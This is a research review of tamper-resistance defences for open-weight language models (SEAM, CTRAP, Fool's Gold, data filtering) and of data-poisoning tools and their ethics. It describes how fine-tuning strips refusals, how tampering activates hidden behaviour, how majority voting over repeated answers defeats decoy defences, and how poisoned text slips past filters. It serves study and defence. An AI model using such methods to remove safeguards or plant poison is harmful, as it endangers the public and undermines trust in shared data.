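$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}+\beta\,\frac{g_h^{\top}g_c}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_c\|},$$

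whose last term is lowest when the gradients are exactly opposed. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse, which also turned out to keep it from collapsing before anyone attacks it.

On Llama-2-7B, the preparation only slightly lowered the model's average score on four standard tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then prepared the model with half the categories in a collection of harmful requests and attacked it with the other half. An automatic classifier produced the harmfulness scores in the table.

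| Step size of the attack | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The protected model collapsed as intended when fine-tuned with large steps, and the attack with the smallest steps was the most effective. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the attack in the top row narrowly succeeds. They also report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to repair, but an attacker can start again from the original download with smaller steps.

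SEAM also remained effective when the researchers hid harmful examples among harmless ones. At the highest share of harmful examples, the unprotected model's harmfulness reached 76.6%, compared with 9.5% for the protected model. Neither model lost general ability, so SEAM seems to have made the model's refusals more robust in addition to adding the self-destruction mechanism. However, the approximation behind the method holds only near the released weights. The gradients change as the weights move, and nothing in the attacker's training keeps them opposed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple variations of a fine-tuning attack have defeated both SEAM and TAR.

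*CTRAP* combines self-destruction with a simulated attack. Its protective training simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that it would answer everything with "error" after that step. The developers had first tested two methods that remove harmful knowledge from Llama-2-7B. Both slowed the attack at the start, but after about 400 steps the attacked models fitted harmful data about as well as an unprotected one. CTRAP's tests assume that a company fine-tunes models for customers and chooses the step size, so one simulated step predicts the real attack better than it would for a downloaded model.

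*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, training the model to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make coffee. A malicious trainer then has to make these good answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues argue that this lowers the quality of the model's answers in general. Their proof concerns a simplified linear model and shows only that such damage occurs under some conditions. A real model might learn to stop giving unrelated answers without getting worse in general.

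### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested how long such protections last. They surveyed fifteen defences and concluded that each one prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly. In the October 2026 version of their study, they applied six of these defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

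The attack was ordinary LoRA training on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. The researchers repeated the attack with three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on protected models and 12 on unprotected ones. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge rated the usefulness of the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

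All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. That count includes a model that rose by only 0.022, so comparing protected models with unprotected ones is a better way to judge the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B with the largest steps, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one at 0.528, so after three passes the protection had made practically no difference. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the unprotected model, so any delay was often short.

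The results varied a good deal between models, however. These four cases, all with the largest steps, show the range:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
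| VAA on Zephyr | never exceeded 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine trains a model to refuse even while a program disturbs its internal features. VAA does something similar with small changes to the weights, and concentrates on the examples the model currently handles worst. VAA on Zephyr was the one clear case of lasting resistance, and it held at all three step sizes. But the preparation had already cut the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425, so honest users would have had a much less capable model.

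On Qwen3, VAA left the attacker with a model that scored about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice tests. This counts as a success for the protector, so *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering, limits how much ability an attack may destroy. CTRAP is designed to make the attacker's model collapse, but on Zephyr the model lost only about an eighth of its ability.

Each setup had only one run, and the study tested neither SEAM nor TAR. Training stopped after three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might fail with more passes. The attack was otherwise easy for the defences to withstand, because the attacker just kept training and never mixed in harmless examples or adapted the attack to the defence.

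A short delay may still stop some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but raises concerns about highly motivated users. Developers seldom publish tests that would show which of these groups a safeguard stops. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported trying malicious fine-tuning before release.

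### Fool's Gold: poison inside the weights

People can also remove a model's refusals without fine-tuning, which bypasses defences built to resist fine-tuning. In *Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that they will succeed. His method produces a model that refuses dangerous requests as usual. Once someone removes the refusals, the model gives fluent, confident answers in which some critical detail is wrong.

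Altering a model before release so that it gives false answers after tampering is very close to data poisoning. The developer trains the model on false answers, as a poisoner would want the malicious trainer to do, but the result stays mostly hidden in the weights until somebody tampers with them. The aim is to make the tampered model untrustworthy. A person who has to spend money and weeks of work acting on an answer has little use for a source that is often wrong and gives no sign of which answers are wrong.

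The training loss has three parts. If $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated removal of its refusals, the first stage of training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta).$$

The first term trains the tampered version to give false answers. The other two train the released version to keep refusing dangerous requests and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. All three terms change the same weights. The tampered original model writes the false answers by changing one critical element in each of its real answers and keeping the tone, format and length the same.

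In the second stage, the program samples many answers from the tampered model, has another AI model judge them, and trains the tampered model to prefer the unusable ones. Neither stage was enough alone. When Russinovich skipped the first stage, only 4.7% of answers had a fatal flaw, hardly more than without protection.

In a harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B, Russinovich trained the model to write a fixed marker phrase in reply to certain prompts. When trained under the simulated attack, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before tampering and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before tampering and 0.14% afterwards. Tampering can therefore activate a hidden behaviour as reliably as it usually removes refusals.

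### How often the answers are wrong

The main test covered eight models from five families. Russinovich removed each model's refusals afresh and asked about chemical and biological hazards, with requests that were not used in training. GPT-4.1 checked the answers for fatal flaws, which are errors that make a procedure fail as written.

| Model after tampering | Fatally flawed answers, unprotected | Fatally flawed answers, Fool's Gold |
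|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

Seven protected models met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. Their answers were fatally flawed 51% to 90% of the time, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without protection. Qwen3.5-9B failed, reaching only half the required 40%. Nearly half of gpt-oss-20b's answers were already fatally flawed without protection, so the protection accounts for only part of its 73%.

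These figures are probably too favourable. A human expert who didn't know which model had written which answer confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed. Correcting for this raises the error rate of the unprotected models too, and cuts the estimated benefit of Fool's Gold roughly in half. The reduced benefit would still be large for several models.

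The wrong answers were also convincing. On two public tests of how well an attack extracts harmful content, the protected models usually scored close to the unprotected ones, because those tests measure how helpful an answer looks. Someone who removes a model's refusals and tries a few questions might therefore think the attack had fully worked. Most other protections for data and models lack this advantage because their effects, such as a distorted face or an incoherent chatbot, are immediately obvious.

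### Asking the same question many times

Repeated questioning weakens the defence, because the details of one answer can be compared with those of another. Suppose that a correct procedure has four critical details and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only

$$0.7^4\approx 24\%$$

of the answers are entirely right, so 76% contain an error. But each true detail appears in most of the answers, and someone who collects enough of them and takes the most common version of each detail will get all four right. The share of flawed answers therefore says little about how much a patient user can recover.

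Russinovich combined 64 answers per request in this way. This produced a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, so the defence fails for that last model against anyone prepared to ask repeatedly. Each test used only 24 requests, so the true rate for Qwen3-14B could be from zero to about 21%. The method gave no valid result for three of the other models because combining answers didn't work reliably on them even without the defence.

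Qwen3-14B seems to have done better because its second stage of training taught it to repeat the same false details, so a majority vote confirms them. In a larger test with 74 requests, a user who trusted only clear majorities would have accepted 15 procedures, 10 of which contained a critical error. Poison works best for this purpose when it is consistent, as with the image cloaks that taught the same mistake through every photograph.

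### Trainers who bring their own data

Russinovich's main claim does not cover anyone who already has correct hazardous information, because the defence is meant to withhold that information. The study still tested several kinds of further training on the altered Qwen3-14B, and the results help in judging data poisoning in general.

Rewarding the model for compliance without checking whether its answers were true left fatal flaws in more than half of them. Fine-tuning on long, correct answers to harmless questions cut the share of answers with fatal flaws from 83% to 42%, but mostly by making the answers vaguer. The share of critical details the model got right stayed at 16%, compared with about 52% for an unprotected model.

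Training on hazardous data repaired much more of the damage. When Russinovich trained the protected model on 100 answers from another, unprotected model, without checking their accuracy, fatal flaws fell to about 30% and the share of correct details rose to 38%. An unprotected model given the same training also ended at 38%, so the result seems to have depended on the new data and very little on the planted errors.

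As a control, Russinovich trained both the protected and unprotected models on 80 of the same answers, rewritten to be false. This training did not repair the protected model, and it made the unprotected one much worse. The unprotected model's rate of fatal flaws rose from 20% to 84%, and its share of correct details fell from 53% to 16%. This is the most direct evidence yet that as few as 80 false examples can spoil a malicious fine-tune of a capable language model.

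A protector might not get the same result by spreading false answers online, because the whole training set in this experiment was false and Russinovich didn't test a mixture. A trainer who only wants to remove refusals also has no reason to train on false answers, since the unprotected model gave better answers before the extra training than after it.

### Where Fool's Gold doesn't apply

The method works only if the developer hasn't already published an unprotected version of the model, since a malicious user could take that one instead. Every model in the study was already public and stood in for a future release. The method also doesn't protect against cleverly worded prompts, which get around refusals without changing the weights. Such prompts produced fatal flaws in 19% of answers from the protected Qwen3-14B, about the same as from the original model. Russinovich hasn't tested the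 defence against the adaptive fine-tuning attacks that have broken other methods.

The protection had some drawbacks for ordinary users. General knowledge and maths scores stayed about the same, but the protected gpt-oss-20b stated a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often in answers to questions about harmless laboratory procedures. A procedure that fails can also still be dangerous. Reviewers judged 6.9% of the protected models' answers potentially more hazardous than the correct ones, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from unprotected models. Innocent people who use a tampered copy could also receive these answers, which raises ethical questions. Russinovich has not released any of the protected models.

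### Leaving the knowledge out

If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning dangerous knowledge, the developer doesn't need to lock up or falsify that knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, substantially resisted training on 305 million tokens about biological threats. The longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues used at most about 14 million tokens, counting repeats, and defeated most of the defences they tested. The comparison is rough, because the first attack had to teach a subject, while the second only had to change how a model responds to requests. That difference is also why filtering lasts longer. An attacker can still remove a filtered model's refusals, but the model then has less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

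Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. A user with documents containing this information can therefore get around the filter without training the model.

Results are less encouraging for Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on public viral sequences, which restored part of the missing ability, including for viruses that were not in the new training data. The recovery was modest. On one test of a prediction relevant to misuse, the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5.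 Experiments with BioRiskEval, a set of tests for open-weight biology models, likewise showed in 2025 that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

The difference probably comes from how easily a trainer can supply the missing material. Public databases hold viral sequences in the form that Evo 2 trains on, and the model has already learned much about how DNA works from other organisms. The knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed is scattered across scientific papers, and a model has to read many of them to piece it together. Filtering therefore protects much better when the missing material is hard to collect than when a trainer can download it in one piece.

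## Poisoning tools in use, and the people they affect

Immunised models have mostly been limited to research, but people already use poisoned data in practice. Artists cloak their pictures, website owners feed false text to crawlers (programs that collect web pages), and Anthropic has built a form of poisoning into one of its products.

### Cloaks for artists

Glaze and Nightshade are by far the most popular of these tools. People had downloaded the two almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Glaze's makers still maintain it, and their website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2, which adds support for newer Nvidia graphics cards.

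Downloads overstate the number of users, because an artist who installs three versions counts three times and some people who download a tool never cloak a picture. Nobody seems to have counted the cloaked pictures online. Reddit posts give some idea of which tools people discuss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities that discuss AI and found 3,312 about a specific action against it. Nightshade had 465 mentions, Glaze had 446, and PhotoGuard, which is meant to stop AI tools from editing photographs, had five. Several of these communities are about AI art, so the sample favours artists' tools, but it gives no sign that many people cloak portraits.

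People who discuss a tool also don't necessarily use it. In the anti-AI communities, 59% of posts about cloaks, poisons and crawler traps only discussed them, and 31% recommended using one. By comparison, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen by July 2025 to block AI crawlers, which keeps a page out of training without falsifying anything.

### False text for crawlers

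Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 and offers website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to feed to AI crawlers. Its founders want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Website owners set their servers to recognise AI crawlers and pass the crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new page each time.

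Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found false claims, misused or invented functions, or broken logic in 68% of those. One sports report described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. The annotators found no errors in the other 32%, so some of the supposed poison may be good training data.

Few people seem to have adopted Poison Fountain. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community. Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training datasets, stored only 14 Poison Fountain pages between January and June 2026, all from the developer's address. Two crawler traps, which lead crawlers through endless generated pages, added 550 distinct documents. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so they may have collected more.

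Once a crawler has stored a page, the usual filters do little to catch the errors. StarCoder2's code filter accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 takes its code from sites like GitHub, so someone would first have to upload the poison there. Less of Poison Fountain's text passed, with 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% surviving three common filters. These filters mostly check form. When the researchers rebuilt one of the crawler traps and removed the full stops at the ends of its paragraphs, the share that survived one filter fell from 91.9% to 16.4%.

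The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a large published training dataset of web text, and found a single page generated by a trap called Nepenthes. Trap pages can therefore reach training data, but one page is very unlikely to affect a model. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to create a backdoor, and all of them trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page, so they don't reinforce each other in that way.

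ShieldFont, a free typeface covered in the press in July 2026, lets writers poison their own text. The page's code contains decoy words, and the font displays the real ones. A person might read "The knight rode his horse into battle" while a crawler collects a sentence in which the knight rides an engine. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* explains that decoys replace about a quarter of the content words, each with the same grammatical role as the original. The makers, the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, found that 55.8% of altered passages no longer made the original factual claim, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*.

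Only about one in ten of the passages that passed one quality filter still passed after ShieldFont replaced words in them, TechSpot reports. ShieldFont therefore works mainly by keeping text out of training data, which may be all a writer wants. Its makers don't claim that it damages models. They recovered every replaced word from their own font file, and a trainer can avoid the decoys by using software to read the text from a screenshot.

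### Fake tools in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, people discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic confirmed the leak, which covered around 500,000 lines of code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

The programmer alex000kim found a setting called "ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC" in the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Such an assistant receives a list of tools it may use, such as one for reading files, with a description of each. When the setting is active, Claude Code sends Anthropic's server a request to add fake tools to that list. A rival who records the sessions to train a competing model would copy the fake tools too, and the new model might learn to call tools that don't exist. Antidistillation sampling changes the model's answers instead.

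The code shows that Anthropic built this mechanism. It runs only if the program includes the feature, the customer uses the program from the command line and connects directly to Anthropic, and a switch that Anthropic controls remotely is on. The leaked files don't show whether Anthropic ever turned the switch on, for how many customers, or whether any copied model got worse. The leak covered only the program that customers run, not the server, which adds the fake tools.

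Because of the leak, copiers now know what to look for, which shows why a poison that depends on secrecy may not last. According to alex000kim, anyone serious could find a way around the mechanism after about an hour with the code, for instance by deleting the request for fake tools before it reaches Anthropic.

### The number of harmful fine-tunes

Most of the available counts concern image generators. Hawkins and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that imitate celebrities and found that uploads were still rising, with almost 2,400 in December 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts uploaded only one each. The targets included little-known people, such as one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

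*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that after Civitai banned such models in May 2025, users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. In the 4chan study by Cui and colleagues, 98.7% of the sexual models people shared were on one public site that archives models removed elsewhere.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), the newest large count, found 23,947 image models on eight sites that openly advertised a use forbidden by at least one major site's rules, mostly sexual content. About 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. Only 935 were for making images of real people, compared with 34,439 in the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues, but the two studies counted differently, so the gap doesn't show that such models have nearly disappeared. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with the "Celebrity"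 tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for ten terms per category, kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a harmful use, and counted versions and copies separately. Neither count includes models that people keep to themselves.

No study seems to have traced a failed harmful fine-tune to poisoned data. Such a study would be hard to do because people rarely publish models that didn't work, and bad settings or too few pictures can also distort a face. The closest thing to field evidence suggests that people can defeat cloaks. In Reddit communities that favour or debate AI, Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts about removing cloaks, getting around them or training on cloaked pictures. Fourteen described a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the cloak failed. The sample is tiny, and people who beat a cloak have more reason to post about it than people who gave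 up.

There are also few opportunities for such a failure, because the popular cloaks protect art and the makers of sexual fakes use photographs. Wang and colleagues did find developers collecting training pictures from the social media accounts of identifiable people, where a cloak for portraits could help. But according to *It Takes a Forum*, 4chan users also share ready-made collections of pictures of their targets, and nobody can cloak those pictures once they have been shared.

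### Costs to creators

The most certain drawbacks fall on creators, who face them whether or not anyone tries to train on their work. The visible changes to their images are well measured, and most artists in Glaze's own survey accepted them. Processing time can be a bigger nuisance. DailyAI reported that Nightshade, when it was new, took 30 to 180 minutes per result, depending on the settings. If each picture takes that long, a portfolio of 30 needs 15 to 90 hours of computing. Faster graphics cards have probably shortened this since.

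Nobody has measured how often a false sense of security leads artists to post more freely, so the harm from it is still a prediction. At least some users know the tools' limits, since 46% of the discussions announcing a tool in the anti-AI communities also contained doubts about it.

Writers who use ShieldFont may lose readers, because search engines index the decoys instead of the real words. Fstoppers warns of lower search rankings, though no figures are available yet.

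### Costs to readers, archives and researchers

Screen readers take their text from the page's code, so they read ShieldFont's decoys aloud to blind readers, who have no easy way to notice that a fluent sentence is false. The makers offer a workaround, but it is unfinished and doesn't fully meet accessibility standards. Translation tools and copying also pick up the wrong words. Nobody has counted how many readers this affects.

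Crawlers have many uses besides collecting data for AI. Tori Noble pointed out on Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists use them for investigations and the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old websites. A trap can waste such a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues tested a trap and an ordinary site of similar design on their own computer. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but in the trap it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests.

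Site owners can limit this harm by sending only known AI crawlers into a trap, and many presumably do. When they don't, other crawlers can still get caught, even if they first check robots.txt, the file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. Nepenthes doesn't list its maze there by default, and Poison Fountain's own address returns generated text even when a crawler asks for robots.txt.

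Shared archives already contain some contamination. Besides the 564 documents from Poison Fountain and the two traps, Common Crawl stored 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of another trap, Iocaine. Linguists and historians who use the archive also get these pages. The amount is negligible now, but a filter strict enough to remove much more generated text could also remove real text. The FineWeb filter already keeps only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, but 13.0% of Poison Fountain's imitation of it.

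### Costs to people who adapt models

An immunised model could hinder anyone who wants to fine-tune it, and most people who fine-tune models are not making deepfakes. Of the 15,349 image models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by name and description, 86% were not meant to depict a real person. Deepfakes made up 7% of the models based on Stable Diffusion and 29% of those based on the newer Flux.

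Many users are at risk. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai in a month. If immunisation accidentally spoiled 1% of them, it would disrupt about 8,700 training runs a month. That is more than three times the number of celebrity models uploaded in December 2024, though the two figures are not directly comparable because many LoRAs are never uploaded.

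So far, this harm exists only in laboratory tests, such as those in which IMMA made a generator worse at drawing unrelated objects. Those tests mostly measured what the released model could still do. To predict the effect on honest users, developers would also need to fine-tune the model on many ordinary tasks and report how often training fails or takes longer. Honest users may be the first to leave a model that is difficult to adapt, because they can choose another and have no particular reason to persist.

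### Costs to the public

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users AI-written answers saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story to a running joke in a Reddit community that tries to feed false claims to AI systems. The community had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

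This is a small but observed harm to the public, though it probably had nothing to do with training. DuckDuckGo's tool looks up web pages when someone asks a question and has a model summarise them. The false posts could therefore reach users without changing any model's weights, and deleting the posts or improving the search would fix the problem. The posts would not affect someone who fine-tunes a model on their own files.

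TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* predicts that poisoning will do more serious damage to the models that hospitals, banks and governments use, because these often learn from smaller datasets with fewer checks. The worry is reasonable, but the article gives no example of such damage. Faulty code could plausibly cause harm too, since a programming model that learned from enough of it might repeat the mistakes in other people's software.

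The prediction looks weaker for large general models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that made up 0.1% of the training text. After the models were trained further into chat assistants, the poison had less effect on the larger ones. Poison also worked less well without the question-and-answer labels of a chat. The 0.1% share is far larger than one trap page in 443 million documents.

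### A poisoned scientific database

The people who bear the cost depend on who else uses the data. Suppose that a public database holds viral sequences, like those that partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities, and that its managers secretly falsify 1% of the records to spoil malicious fine-tuning. In a given year, 10,000 honest researchers and 10 malicious trainers each download 200 records. (All these numbers are made up.) The chance that a user receives at least one false record is

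$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

About 8,700 honest researchers and nine malicious trainers would get false data. Two wrong records would probably make little difference to a malicious trainer's model, which learns general patterns from all 200. But an honest researcher may depend on one particular record. A laboratory that designs a diagnostic test around a false sequence, for example, could end up with a test that misses the virus.

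The database's managers might have to falsify half of its records to do real damage to the fine-tune. A researcher who needs a single record would then have an even chance of getting a false one. The managers could instead falsify only the records of the most dangerous viruses, but people who develop vaccines and tests need those records to be accurate.

Older copies make the imbalance worse, because a malicious trainer can use a copy from before the change, while researchers tracking an outbreak need the newest entries. Honest users would also find many of the errors, because their experiments would fail or their results would disagree with other laboratories'. Once they published corrections, malicious trainers could read those too.

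The managers could give the true records only to researchers whose identity they had checked. That would spare most honest users the false records, but the managers could then refuse everyone else, which would keep the true records from malicious trainers just as well without putting false ones into circulation. The false records would help only if a malicious trainer believed them and had no other source.

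## Ethical and legal arguments about sabotaging training

The ethics of data poisoning depend largely on who else uses the data and what happens to people who rely on it. Someone who alters their own holiday photographs to disrupt models trained on them harms almost nobody, but false records in a public virus database would reach far more honest researchers than people training models for malicious purposes.

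### Altering one's own work

People are free to change their own work before they publish it. A photographer can blur a face or add a watermark, and nobody has a claim to the untouched original. In their survey of protective alterations, Zhang and colleagues add a practical reason: owners control a picture only until they release it, while lawsuits and regulatory action come after the misuse. The visual communication researcher T.J. Thomson suggests that poisoning can be seen as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

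However, the right to alter something doesn't include the right to mislead people who depend on it. A baker may change a recipe, but must tell customers if it now contains peanuts. People who view a cloaked portrait lose very little, because it looks nearly the same as the original, but someone who follows a falsified safety manual could get hurt. The argument is therefore strong for pictures but weak for text and data that people rely on to be true.

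### The trainer's consent

Ben Zhao, whose laboratory built Nightshade, told Communications of the ACM that the tool affects companies that collect pictures despite opt-out lists. An artist can give clean files to anyone who asks, so on this view the poisoned files reach only people who didn't ask.

But many people may lawfully train on others' work without asking. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) argues that training on copyrighted works is likely fair use, the main US exception to copyright. EU law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and owners can't override this by contract or technical measures. Others may mine such works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. So a university researcher who trains on cloaked pictures may have broken no rule.

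Zhao could reply that most creators would still say no. According to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, creators overwhelmingly want AI companies to ask permission and pay, yet when the music library AudioSparx made a training deal, only 10% of its members opted out. Not opting out is therefore poor evidence of consent. Opting out may also come too late. Yacura (2024) points out in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's form for artists covers only "future" datasets.

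Even a trainer who wants to respect opt-outs may never see them. Mark Nottingham notes that websites commonly strip image metadata, which can include the owner's instructions. This removes the warning but leaves the cloak in the picture. The claim that a cloak affects only people who train without permission is roughly true if the artist offers clean copies and the picture stays on the artist's own site, but much less true once the picture has entered a shared collection.

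### Decoys in computer security

Security specialists have used deception for decades. Russinovich traces the method behind Fool's Gold to Clifford Stoll, who planted fake documents in the 1980s to track a computer intruder. Later defenders built honeypots, which are fake systems meant to attract intruders, and stored false passwords beside real ones so that any attempt to use a false one would reveal a theft.

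These decoys are widely accepted partly because honest people have little reason to touch them. The defender places them inside a private system, watches them and can remove them. Poison on a public website, by contrast, can reach anyone, and its maker can't take back the copies.

Fool's Gold falls somewhere in between, because its false answers appear only in tampered copies. But the person who removed a model's refusals often isn't its only user. Russinovich notes that versions without refusals appear online within days of almost every popular release. A novelist or a curious teenager might download one without having tampered with anything.

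### Civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University make the political case for poisoning in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026). They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience helps stabilise a constitutional system, even though it is illegal by definition. They argue that poisoning may be justified in the same way if the state lets AI companies seriously damage people's privacy, work or safety. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) similarly presents poisoning as a response to unequal ownership and exploitation of data: "If everyone wants your data, oblige them."

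The comparison is imperfect because Rawls had in mind a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, while a poison usually works best if nobody notices it. The Monash researchers also compare poisoning to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute, but that sabotage affects guests who are not part of the dispute. The researchers warn that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

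Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright, contract and anti-hacking claims that data owners can already bring. Supporters of poisoning can fairly answer that an individual artist can't afford to sue a large company, and that lawsuits take years. But this supports poisoning only if poisoning achieves more than suing would. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that it does, because cloaks protect particular works but don't change the wider use of creative work.

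Protest doesn't always require secrecy or damage. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group that wears make-up designed to confuse face recognition, mainly to protest against police use of the technology. Everyone can see the make-up, so it works as a protest even if it doesn't fool a camera.

Civil disobedience is mostly the wrong argument for poisoning data against malicious fine-tuning. It applies to injustices that the state permits, but someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate is often breaking the law. The classmate who cloaks her pictures is defending herself, which needs much less justification than a political campaign.

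### Trust in shared data

*Data Leverage* (2020), which generally favours giving the public more power over technology companies, concedes that poisoning "involves deception" and must affect other users to harm a company.

The damage also extends to unaltered data. If a researcher downloads 200 records and knows that two are false, but not which two, she has to check all 200. Once the managers of a database have falsified records, users have reason to doubt the rest, and a promise not to do it again may not restore their confidence.

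*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a study of how poisoned datasets mislead AI systems that do research, opposes anyone carrying out this kind of poisoning under any circumstances. The team kept its poisoned data off the public internet, put it behind a password and built a special tool to feed it to the systems under test.

People use a scientific archive because they expect somebody to keep the errors out, so poisoning one can't be defended by saying that the web is already full of false text and no sensible person trusts all of it. That argument is reasonable for a joke page on a personal website.

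### Arms races and false confidence

Poisoning gives AI companies a reason to build better filters, which in turn give poisoners a reason to hide their work more carefully. *Data Leverage* warns that the public could lose this contest, because a company's data scientists may find a defence against any given technique. Tech Monitor reports that the security researcher Florian Tramèr also expects future filters and models to cope with tools such as Nightshade.

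Data poisoning and defences against adversarial attacks can both do harm. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Nightshade's co-developer Shawn Shan discusses uses by companies, such as making a model draw Teslas when someone asks for luxury cars. He compares the risk to digital rights management, which protects copyright but has also led to plenty of misuse. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney and colleagues argue that defences can help governments suppress dissent, for instance by making face recognition harder to evade.

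Still, much of this race would happen without Nightshade, because AI companies have to filter out hostile poison anyway. Researchers who break cloaks also have a decent defence. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Kapur and colleagues (2025) admit that their method could help people copy artists' styles. They published it because it combines simple steps, including ordinary JPEG compression, and its success shows how vulnerable existing poisons are. Withholding such a finding would mostly prevent artists from learning about the weakness.

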